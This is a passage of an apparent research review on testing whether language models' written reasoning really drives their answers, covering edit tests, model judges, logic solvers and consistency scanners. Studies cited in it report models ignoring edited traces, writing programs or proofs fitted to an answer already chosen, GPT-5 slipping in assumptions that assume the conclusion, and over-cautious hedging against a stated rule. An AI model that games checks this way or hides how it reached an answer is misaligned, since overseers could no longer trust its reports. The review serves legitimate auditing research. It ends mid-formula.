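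All but one of the 218 errors were too cautious. If Haiku had just been bad at comparing numbers, more of the mistakes should have gone the other way. Wang concludes that a tendency to hedge overrode the rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the misapplication rate from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, which supports this conclusion. Auditors can tell an undeclared influence from a slip when a few hundred failures go in the same direction, but not from a single failed recomputation.

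The last step is less reliable when the action is more complicated than a single word. Foutter and colleagues studied a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, declares it by choosing from a fixed list (such as "yield" or "lane keeping") and then outputs 24 points for the car to follow over six seconds. They checked five links in this chain on about 20,000 scenes from German roads. The table gives, for three versions of the model, the percentage of traces in which each link was consistent.

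| Link | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for driving accuracy | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image to scene description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Scene description to justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Justification to declared manoeuvre | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Declared manoeuvre to path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Justification to path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
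| All five links | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

An auditor who compared only the justification with the declared manoeuvre would have found about 95% agreement in every version, but in the first version the path matched the justification less than half the time. In one test scene with a cyclist added to the road, the version rewarded for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether a path fits a sentence, because no formula can determine this. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The consistency reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini also scored the results. Some of the improvement in the last column may therefore come from learning what Gemini labels as consistent.

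### Asking a second model whether the conclusion follows

For free-text reasoning, a judge like this is often the only practical check. It needs careful instructions, because a model asked to check consistency can easily start grading the answer instead. A prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tells the judge not to report an inconsistency just because it would have graded differently. A verdict of "true" on a rubric item is consistent only if the explanation supports every required part, while a verdict of "false" is consistent if the explanation shows that at least one part is missing. An explanation too vague to support its verdict counts as inconsistent. The judge in *AutoRubric* (2025), which checks answers to visual mathematics problems, writes out the conclusion the reasoning supports, then compares it with the stated answer.

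*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) applies the approach to transcripts of AI safety evaluations. The scanner prompts a model to classify each transcript as consistent, not applicable or one of six kinds of inconsistency. It checks the kinds in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits, to avoid putting every odd transcript in the most familiar category.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts. Most of the inconsistent ones were real transcripts with the reasoning or the answer altered by hand. In the table, precision is the share of the scanner's labels that were right, and recall is the share of actual cases it labelled correctly.

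| Kind | Description | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text does not engage with the question | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible directions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer another | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
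| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The other 28 transcripts were consistent, not applicable or borderline. The scanner recognised all the consistent ones but correctly labelled none of the cases of contradictory reasoning. Santano suggests that contradiction is a matter of degree, or that the altered examples were too subtle. Each kind had only four to seven examples, so one transcript can move a score by more than ten points. The choice of judge also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6, which produced these results, had an overall F1 score of 0.82, against 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

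Santano then ran the scanner on three safety evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. A fourth model, GPT-5.4, was planned but returned no visible reasoning under the settings used. On MORU, a set of open-ended moral questions, the scanner flagged about 1% of transcripts from Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% from gpt-oss. Rates were mostly higher on SAD, a multiple-choice test of what a model knows about itself. On its questions about stages of training, the rates were 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss. The third evaluation, Agentic Misalignment, produced no flags, but it had only one sample per model and so provides almost no evidence.

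Santano's explanation is that a multiple-choice format encourages models to treat reasoning as a formality. The flags may also reflect what the providers returned as much as how the models decided. Gemini's interface returned only a summary of its reasoning, and most of its flags on the training-stages questions were for reasoning that was too thin. Many of DeepSeek's flags were for absent reasoning, and the reasoning field is empty in a published example.

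Individual flags also need checking. In one clear reversal, Gemini's summary ended with the conclusion that a piece of text came from an evaluation, but the model answered "pretraining". In a more doubtful case, gpt-oss considered giving general advice about protecting organisms near a drill site, then decided on "a brief refusal" and gave one. The scanner flagged this as abandonment because the answer left out the advice.

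### How well model judges find broken and missing steps

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured the accuracy of such judges on a larger scale. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then damaged them in known ways. One way was to replace a middle step with a plausible one that did not follow from the steps before it. They call this a test of causality, but it tests whether the written steps follow logically, not whether they produced the answer. The three judges were models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

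| Test | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one step: broken steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Judging one step: sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Judging a whole solution: damaged solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Judging a whole solution: sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Judging a whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

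The judges caught most of the broken steps, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the perfect solutions. That would be a serious problem in an audit where most traces are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain a broken step. At o4-mini's rates for whole solutions, the judge would flag about 47 of the 50, along with about 384 sound traces, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Showing the judge one step at a time, along with the steps before it, lowers the false alarm rate per step, but false alarms still add up over a long trace.

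The other kind of damage removed steps, and the judges rated how complete the remaining reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, their average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, while a reference score from GPT-4.1, which had access to what was missing, averaged 2.17. As the share of middle steps removed rose from 10% to 70%, the judges' averages fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, while the reference fell by 1.3. The reference also came from a model, but every judge gave higher scores than the reference at every level of damage. For a rubric with a known list of items, a program that counts the steps is a much safer way to find an omission.

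A logic solver can do part of the judge's work. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into a logical formula, then uses a solver to test whether the formula follows from what came before. Suppose a trace concludes that Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" needs a premise that the trace never states, about how age relates to birth year. The system supplies that premise, records it as common sense and continues. If the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the solver would have rejected it.

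Only 45.2% of traces passed on logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. Passing traces had correct answers 94.1%, 84.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. The published rates imply that failing traces still had correct answers about 79% of the time on tax law and about 80% on biomedical questions. On ordinary text, then, a failure often means that the system couldn't translate a step or find a premise for it. A pass is also imperfect evidence for an audit, because the system may have filled a gap that the model left in its reasoning.

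### Testing whether a step rests on its evidence

A trace can agree with its answer and still cite evidence that doesn't support it. The essay grader might mark "backs the thesis with evidence" as true and point to a paragraph that contains none. Karim and colleagues test for this by hiding the cited passage. The model writes each step as a claim with references to numbered passages. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the claim is supported, first with the full text (p₁) and then with the cited passages replaced by a marker that says "redacted" (p₀). The step passes if

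KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) ≥ KL(τ ‖ p₀),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability is from another and τ is the level of confidence that the evidence must justify, 0.75 in their tests. Suppose the verifier's probability is 0.10 without the passage. The evidence must then supply about 1.7 bits. If the probability with the passage is 0.90, it supplies about 2.5 bits and the step passes. If it is 0.60, it supplies only about 1.1 bits and the step fails.

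On a synthetic recall task with Mistral-7B, answers were correct for 99.5% of traces that passed and 63.7% of flagged traces. On reading-comprehension questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.3% and 61.5%, and only about a fifth of traces passed. However, the formula also passes a claim that the verifier rates at 0.70 without the passage and 0.80 with it, even though the passage made little difference. And since the verifier reads the redacted text, the test measures whether the passage supports the claim but doesn't show whether the original model used it. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could settle on its answer first and then write a trace that passes.

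A saved transcript can't show whether the model responds to a premise, so an auditor has to run the model again. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) did this with GPT-4o on 50 logic puzzles about invented categories, such as "every wumpus is a tumpus". The test replaces the category that a premise leads to with a new made-up word throughout the puzzle. If a step's conclusion changes to match, the step depends on that premise. A second run rewords the premise without changing its meaning, to check that the model isn't just reacting to different wording.

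The puzzles come with known proofs, so Nakamura could check the results. The test caught all 150 cases in which a premise determined the category in a step's conclusion. Its overall F1 score was 0.806, against 0.343 for a method that only compares repeated answers. Most of its false alarms came from random variation between runs, which repeating the test could reduce.

Nakamura also reports that 66% of the correctly solved puzzles had at least one step that did not respond to a premise it needed. Every case involved a premise that introduces an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". If the test renames "wumpus" everywhere, a model that reasons perfectly will still conclude that Alex is a tumpus, so the figure reflects a limitation of the test rather than widespread faulty reasoning. The figure was 28% in an earlier version of the study, before Nakamura corrected how the software generated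 the altered puzzles and matched the model's steps to the proof.

The same blind spot may explain many of the 30 cases in which a step cited a premise but did not change when the premise did. Changing the word in only one premise breaks the chain of reasoning, which helps find dependencies that the first method misses. But it also affects every later step, so Nakamura had to filter out those knock-on changes, and the F1 score rose only slightly, to 0.819.

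## Editing a structured trace to see whether the answer changes

Recomputing the essay grade can't show whether the model used its marks. A more direct test is to change a mark and have the model write the grade again.

### The logic of the test

The record true, true, false, true has a grade of 6. The auditor changes the evidence item to false, deletes the grade and asks the model for a new one, leaving the essay and the instructions unchanged. Under the rubric, the grade should now be 3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4. If the model writes 4, the marks affect the grade. If it writes 6 again, the grade probably depends on something else, such as the essay itself.

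The auditor replaces the trace M with an edited version M* while holding the input X fixed, then compares the new answer with C(M*), the answer that the rule C assigns to the edited trace. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes that this edit can distinguish: perfect stepwise reasoning, in which the answer depends only on the written step, and perfect skip-step reasoning, in which it depends only on the input.

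A badly made edit can spoil the test. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts an edit only if it isolates one change and doesn't give away the expected new answer. The method also specifies in advance which direction the answer should move, and reports no result for sensitivity to edits if fewer than two edits qualify. Suppose the essay record had a comment beside each mark. Changing the evidence mark to false but leaving the comment "cites two surveys" would make the record contradict itself, while adding "so the grade is 4" would give away the answer.

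### Twelve models on four tasks

Somov and colleagues ran this test on twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They switched off random sampling, and also the Qwen models' private reasoning mode. The four tasks were:

| Benchmark | Input | Trace | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | 6 to 8 true/false rubric items | Flip items | 1,233 |
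| AVeriTeC | A factual claim with evidence | Yes/no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | A statement and a table | A query that tests the statement | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and an input | The values of the variables at each line | Change a value | 788 |

The experimenters put the edited trace at the start of the model's reply, added a label such as "Final grade", and let the model continue, so it only had to supply the answer.

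If the model's trace was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one. For example, Qwen-3 8B had filled in the checklist for a student's chemistry answer incorrectly and given a 6. After receiving the correct checklist, which had two items marked true, it changed the grade to 2. If the trace was right, the researchers corrupted it. On another student's answer, the same model had correctly marked seven items true and given a 7. When the researchers flipped one of those items to false, the model changed the grade to 6.

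A corrupted trace gives stronger evidence than a corrected one about whether the model uses the trace. After a correction, the model could reach the right answer by ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. A corrupted trace implies an answer that is wrong for the input, so a model that works only from the input will not give that answer.

The main score is strict. It counts a record only if the answer agrees with the trace both before and after the edit:

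F_strong = (number of records where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*) / N,

where m* and y* are the edited trace and the new answer, and the other symbols are as in the agreement rate F. The gap between ordinary agreement and this strict score is meant to expose models that look consistent until someone changes the trace. Averaged over the twelve models, the percentages were:

| Task | Agreed before the edit | Agreed after the edit | Agreed both times | Gap |
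|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
| Table checking (TabFact) | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |
| Code tracing (CRUXEval) | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on every task except table checking. That range seems to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. Including it raises the top of the range to 24.

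These gaps overstate how often the models ignored an edit. The strict score cannot exceed ordinary agreement, so any random error widens the gap. A grader that always uses its marks but adds them wrongly one time in five, at random, would pass each check 80% of the time and both checks 64% of the time. It would have a gap of 16 points without taking any shortcut.

Comparing agreement before and after the edit is more informative. On chemistry grading, agreement fell by only about 6 points, so much of that 18-point gap could come from errors in addition. It fell by about 15 points on fact-checking and 16 on code tracing, which is better evidence that the edit itself caused disagreement. On table checking, agreement rose, probably because many of the edits replaced a faulty query with a correct one, and a model could then match the query's result just by reading the table.

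### Why capable models did worse on code tracing

On code tracing, larger Qwen models agreed with their own traces more often but were no better at following an edited one. Before the edit, agreement rose from 26% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version to 74% for the 235-billion version. After the edit, agreement was 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. Qwen3-235B agreed both times on only 16% of records, which is its strict score.

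Somov and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. The function and its input are still in the prompt, so a model that is good at code can work out the result directly from them. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and returns double the result. For an input of 3, the trace records y = 4 and the answer is 8. They changed the trace to y = 7, which implies an answer of 14. A strong model can still compute 8 from the function, but a weak one may need the recorded value to get any answer at all.

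Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Llama-3.1 70B agreed with the edited trace 47% of the time, the best result of the twelve. The pattern seems to depend on whether the model can do the task without the trace. On fact-checking, models gave the right verdict 82% of the time without filling in a checklist. On chemistry grading, they gave the right grade only 27% of the time without the rubric marks, so they had little alternative to using them. On that task, Qwen3-235B's grade matched its marks 83% of the time both before and after the edit.

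### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

In the code example, a model that answers 8 gives the function's correct output, but the test counts this as a failure because the model didn't follow the false value in the trace. The chemistry prompt has the same problem. It tells the model to fill in the checklist strictly from the student's answer and, in its standard form, doesn't mention that anyone might alter the checklist afterwards. A teacher who found a wrong tick on her marking sheet would probably correct it before adding up the marks.

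A model that rejects a false edit may still have used its marks to reach the original grade. But if a teacher overrules one of the model's marks and the grade doesn't change as it should, that is a problem for the teacher whatever the cause.

If models reject edits because the edits look like mistakes, telling them the edits are deliberate should help. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. In one, they told the model that an outside party might have altered the trace and that it should give the trace priority over the original context. In the other, they called the trace "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model it would be judged only on whether it complied.

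The paper describes the gains as limited and inconsistent, which is true overall, but several larger models improved a lot on fact-checking. With the strongest prompt, the strict score rose from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. Evidently, these models could follow an altered checklist but had often given the evidence priority unless told otherwise. On code tracing, Qwen-3 8B stayed at 0.30 and Qwen3-235B stayed below 0.2 whatever the prompt.

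Some fact-checking results got worse, falling from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B and from 0.10 to 0.01 for Qwen3-235B. The larger model's accuracy also dropped to zero on a two-way choice, which suggests the software could no longer find a verdict in its replies.

Somov and colleagues found that, on most tasks, models followed corruptions more often than true corrections. This is the reverse of what we would expect if models rejected edits because they were false, but it doesn't rule out that explanation. The researchers made corrections only where the model had misread the input, so a true correction may have looked false to the model, and those records may also have been harder.

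An auditor can avoid some of this ambiguity by changing the rule instead of the record, because a new rule doesn't contradict anything in the essay. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with rubrics for medical conversations. It kept the conversation and the response the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, though they were checked manually. Even so, the rates are far below what one would expect from judges that apply the criterion they are given.

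### Separating bad arithmetic from a shortcut

A model may also use the edited trace but fail to work out what it implies. To remove this difficulty, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool, an outside program that applies the rule. The model still writes the trace, but the program computes the answer from it. For the essay record, the model would send the list true, false, false, true, and the program would return 4.

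In most cases, the gap between agreement and the strict score fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, which still had gaps of 26 and 18 points. Somov and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to write the tool call correctly. The size of the improvement is uncertain in at least one case, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap on fact-checking as 0.41 in one place and 0.63 in another.

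They conclude that the gap is largely computational, but on code tracing they read the same kind of improvement as proof that models had been bypassing the trace. Adding the tool can't show which explanation is right, because it removes both the calculation and the opportunity to answer from the input. The model only has to copy the trace into the call, and the test checks whether it copied the edited version.

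A simpler way to separate the two explanations is to give the model the edited marks and the points for each item, without the essay, and ask for the total. If it answers 4 there but 6 when the essay is present, addition is not the problem.

Using the tool made answers depend on the traces but did not make the answers more accurate. Average accuracy on chemistry grading was 28% without the tool and 29% with it. Accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on table checking, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on code tracing. Malformed tool calls may explain some of these losses. But if a model writes a faulty query and would still have answered correctly from the table, running the query will turn a right answer into a wrong one. An operator who enforces the declared procedure should expect to see errors that were hidden when the model could answer without following its trace.

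### Training a model to follow its trace

Somov and colleagues also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response in each pair it is shown. They trained Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B to favour the response that followed the edited trace over the one that kept the original answer.

On chemistry grading, Qwen's strict score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, while Llama's rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. On code tracing, Qwen's score rose from 0.30 to 0.37 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.34, though Llama's result varied widely between training runs.

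On fact-checking, training made Qwen much more accurate without making it follow edits. Its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its agreement with its own checklist from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strict score went from 0.31 to 0.29. When a model fills in more checklists correctly and gives more correct verdicts, the two will match more often, even if neither depends on the other. An auditor who only recomputed the verdicts would have wrongly concluded that training made Qwen follow its checklist.

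In a follow-up, *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model writes its reasoning as a graph, which is a list of numbers and operations that a program can execute, and then states an answer. The researchers first trained the models on example graphs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded, among other things, stated answers that matched the graph's result. The reinforcement learning raised the average strict score from 44.0% to 48.2% on generated arithmetic problems, from 21.4% to 40.2% on competition mathematics and from 49.4% to 52.4% on logic questions.

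Even with a direct reward for agreement, the models often failed to follow an edit. On the generated arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's answer matched its own graph 90% of the time but the edited graph only 65%.

Every model had a strict score of zero on a fourth set of problems. These were well-known school word problems in which the researchers had redefined the arithmetic signs, so that "+" might mean "add and then subtract 2". Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result under the new definitions 44.3% of the time. Only 0.2% of its stated answers were right under those definitions, while 42.0% matched the answers to the original problems.

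Senatorov and colleagues infer that the model wrote a sound graph and then recalled a memorised answer, and they found other signs that it had seen the original problems in training. But the scores can't distinguish this from a model that followed its graph and used ordinary arithmetic, because that model would also produce the original answers, about as often as its graphs were right. It would be using the trace but breaking the rule for reading it.

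This follow-up is not an independent replication, since three of its four authors also worked on the original study. The two studies also don't show how today's strongest models would do. The largest model in either has 235 billion parameters, and Somov and colleagues tested it with private reasoning switched off. If a model reasons privately first, that reasoning may already contain the original marks and grade. If the auditor then edits only the visible record, a model that repeats the 6 may be following its private reasoning.

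### Letting a program compute the answer

If a model can't be trusted to apply the rule, a developer can have a program do it every time. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a solver, an ordinary program, executes them to get the answer. The model never states an answer itself. They found that this beat ordinary written reasoning on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

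*Logic-LM* (2023) divided the work in the same way for logic problems, and its guarantee applies only if the problem is translated correctly. If the translation is wrong, the solver still derives its answer from the trace, but it solves the wrong problem.

Rubric grading now often works this way. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, a model marks each rubric item pass or fail and a fixed formula computes the score as

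s = (sum of the weights of the items passed) / (sum of all the weights).

The essay record would score 6/8, or 0.75. Changing the evidence mark to false would lower the score to 4/8, and the model could not leave the grade unchanged. An auditor of such a system doesn't need an edit test for the last step, because they can inspect the formula.

Some systems also use code to mark individual criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) does this for criteria that a program can settle, such as word counts and forbidden terms. The model still judges relevance and the quality of reasoning. In the essay rubric, code might detect a list of sources, but it could not easily decide whether the evidence supports the thesis.

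### Traces written to fit an answer

Executing the trace guarantees that the trace produced the answer, but not that the model followed the procedure when writing the trace. A grader can still choose marks to fit a grade and have the program add them up.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often something similar happens when models write programs. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B problems such as scheduling meetings, and told them to write a program to solve each problem rather than solve it themselves. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model worked on the solution in its private reasoning anyway, and in 77% it reached a complete answer before writing the program.

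Most programs then computed the answer afresh. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or 9%, took something from the answer in the private reasoning. The researchers found three forms of this, using another model to classify the programs and checking a sample by hand:

- 47 programs simply printed the answer.
- 88 did some computing but had decisions from the private reasoning written into them.
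- 28 ran a real search, arranged so that it would arrive at the answer the model already had.

When that earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that simply printed it was correct, while about a third of the 84 programs that computed the answer afresh were. Another 37 of those 84 still produced the same wrong answer as the private reasoning. The programs and the reasoning may have relied on the same misreading of the problem, or the classifier may have missed subtler borrowing. When the earlier answer was right, programs of every kind were correct at least 93% of the time, so checking the output could not tell them apart.

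A model can also bias its translation of a problem so that the desired conclusion follows. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic problems from English into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, the paper found no systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

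The result changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the model not to alter its translation once it began the proof. GPT-5 added new assumptions in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion itself. A program could catch such additions by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added assumptions, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, and a model used as a judge missed the errors. In one problem, the premise gave the place where someone had won, and the conclusion concerned the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event would make the theorem trivial, then used that reading. The proof was valid, and every later step followed from the trace.

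Withholding the details of a problem works better than telling a model not to solve it in advance. When Amonkar and colleagues gave models that instruction, the share of reasoning spent on solving fell by only about a quarter. They then replaced the names, times and places in scheduling problems with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the model could not work out the answer and write a program to fit it. This removed 97% of the solving without reducing accuracy.

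An operator can't hide the essay from a model that has to grade it, but could hide how many points each criterion is worth. A model that doesn't know that the thesis is worth 3 points and the sources 1 can't easily choose marks to reach a particular total. A good overall impression of the essay could still raise all its marks, which is called a halo effect. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the model judge one criterion at a time in its main runs.

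Code that replaces a model's marks can preserve the model's errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) moves a criterion into code only if the code matches the majority of five model judges at least 90% of the time. If most of the judges make the same mistake, the code that best matches them will repeat it. The full procedure, which also clarifies the wording of the remaining criteria, increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with humans.

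## Editing free-text reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Some graders explain a grade in prose instead of filling in fields. For the essay with the marks true, true, false, true, such a grader might write: "The essay states a clear thesis, for 3 points. It cites two surveys in support, which makes 5. It never answers the other side. It lists its sources, so the total is 6." An auditor can rewrite the second sentence to say that the essay offers no support, much as they would flip the evidence mark in a rubric. The last sentence still gives a total of 6. The auditor has to decide whether to keep that sentence, delete it or have the model write it again.

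### Four early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed four tests that later studies still use, each meant to detect a particular way reasoning can be unfaithful. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each.

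- **Truncation** cuts the reasoning after each sentence and asks for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest is probably post-hoc.
- **Mistake insertion** replaces one sentence with a version that contains an error, then has the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, the model may be ignoring its reasoning.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the beginning of the reasoning. If the model had hidden useful information in its choice of words, accuracy should fall.
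- **Filler** replaces the reasoning with rows of dots. If the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows, dots should help too.

Filler did not raise accuracy and paraphrasing barely lowered it, so neither extra computation nor coded wording seemed to explain why reasoning helped this model. Results on the other two tests varied widely by task. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

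How much the model's answers depended on its reasoning did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. This is also the most likely explanation for the strong models that ignored edited code traces.

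### Why prose is harder to edit than fields

When an auditor flips a rubric mark, the rubric determines the new grade, but an edit to prose often doesn't determine a new answer. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question asks what percentage of all the people own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the model then calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. A model that followed the altered reasoning and then picked the closest option would therefore have kept its original answer of 7.2%, and the test would have counted it as unaffected by the mistake.

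Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, avoid this problem by generating arithmetic, logic-circuit and network puzzles for which a program can compute the right answer after any edit. They point out that most natural-language tasks have no such reference answer. Without one, an auditor can tell that an answer changed, but not whether the change was correct.

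Free-text reasoning also tends to include the final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school maths problems, most of which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of each solution cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of that drop seems to come from the answer line rather than the last reasoning steps, because when Garcia removed the line and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

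Garcia also combined good and bad reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The same model was 95% accurate with bad reasoning and the right answer line, but 40% accurate with good reasoning and the wrong line. The effect was weaker in larger models, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1% of the time. The solutions came from the benchmark, so these results show how models use a solution they are given, which may differ from how they use their own. Even so, if an auditor edits the reasoning but leaves "so the total is 6" in place, the test may only measure whether the grader can copy that number.

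Deleting everything after the edit removes the stated total, but also any later steps that the answer needed. Having the model regenerate the rest keeps the reasoning complete, but the model may then reverse the edit. For example, the edited essay reasoning could continue, "Actually, it does cite two surveys," and arrive at 6 again.

### Inserting a wrong argument

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, RFEval, around this kind of response. It has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, maths, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's private reasoning and let the model continue.

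A model passes on a problem only if it meets two conditions. First, its stance must be coherent, meaning that in each run, with or without the inserted argument, its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion. The model may switch conclusions partway, but only if it identifies what was wrong with the earlier text. Second, the insertion must have a causal effect, meaning that the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer differs from the original. Han and colleagues score only cases where the inserted argument contradicts the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

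Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the scored cases failed. Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the lowest, at 26.1%. The average pass rate was 24% on code and 28% on maths, but 70% on legal questions. Most failures came from incoherence after the insertion. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often abandoned the inserted argument as soon as they resumed generating text. Some Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often reached one conclusion in their reasoning and then gave a different answer. Han and colleagues use the term *silent correction* for cases where a model drops the flawed argument without saying so.

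A silent correction is a fault in the record, because a reader sees an argument for one answer followed by a different answer. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning a model writes without edits, which was incoherent much less often. Under a literal reading of the second condition, a model also fails if it openly explains the flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. This may partly explain the low scores on maths and code, where a capable model can check the argument against the problem.

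Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suspect the cause is the usual rewards for answers and format, which don't explicitly encourage coherence.

### Replacing a step and regenerating the rest

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, makes a smaller edit. The method reverses the logic of the first step, has a GPT-4o agent regenerate everything after it, and compares the new answer a* with the original answer a. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates their similarity S from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is

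φ = 1 − S(a, a*).

Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers remain very similar despite a strong contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths.

These figures need caution because the paper describes a set of 500 queries but reports an audit of 30 traces, and the three percentages could not all come from fewer than 40 traces. The interpretation is also doubtful. In one case, the edit made the agent begin by denying that humans cause global warming, but its final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh calls this post-hoc justification, but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. If the correction is in the text, the final answer may well depend on the text. The high rates for science show that GPT-4o does not give up a well-known fact because of one false sentence,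 which is usually what its users would want.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace each step in turn with an irrelevant fact from a related subject, rewritten in the model's style. Instead of waiting for the answer to change, they measure how much less probable the original answer becomes:

s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′),

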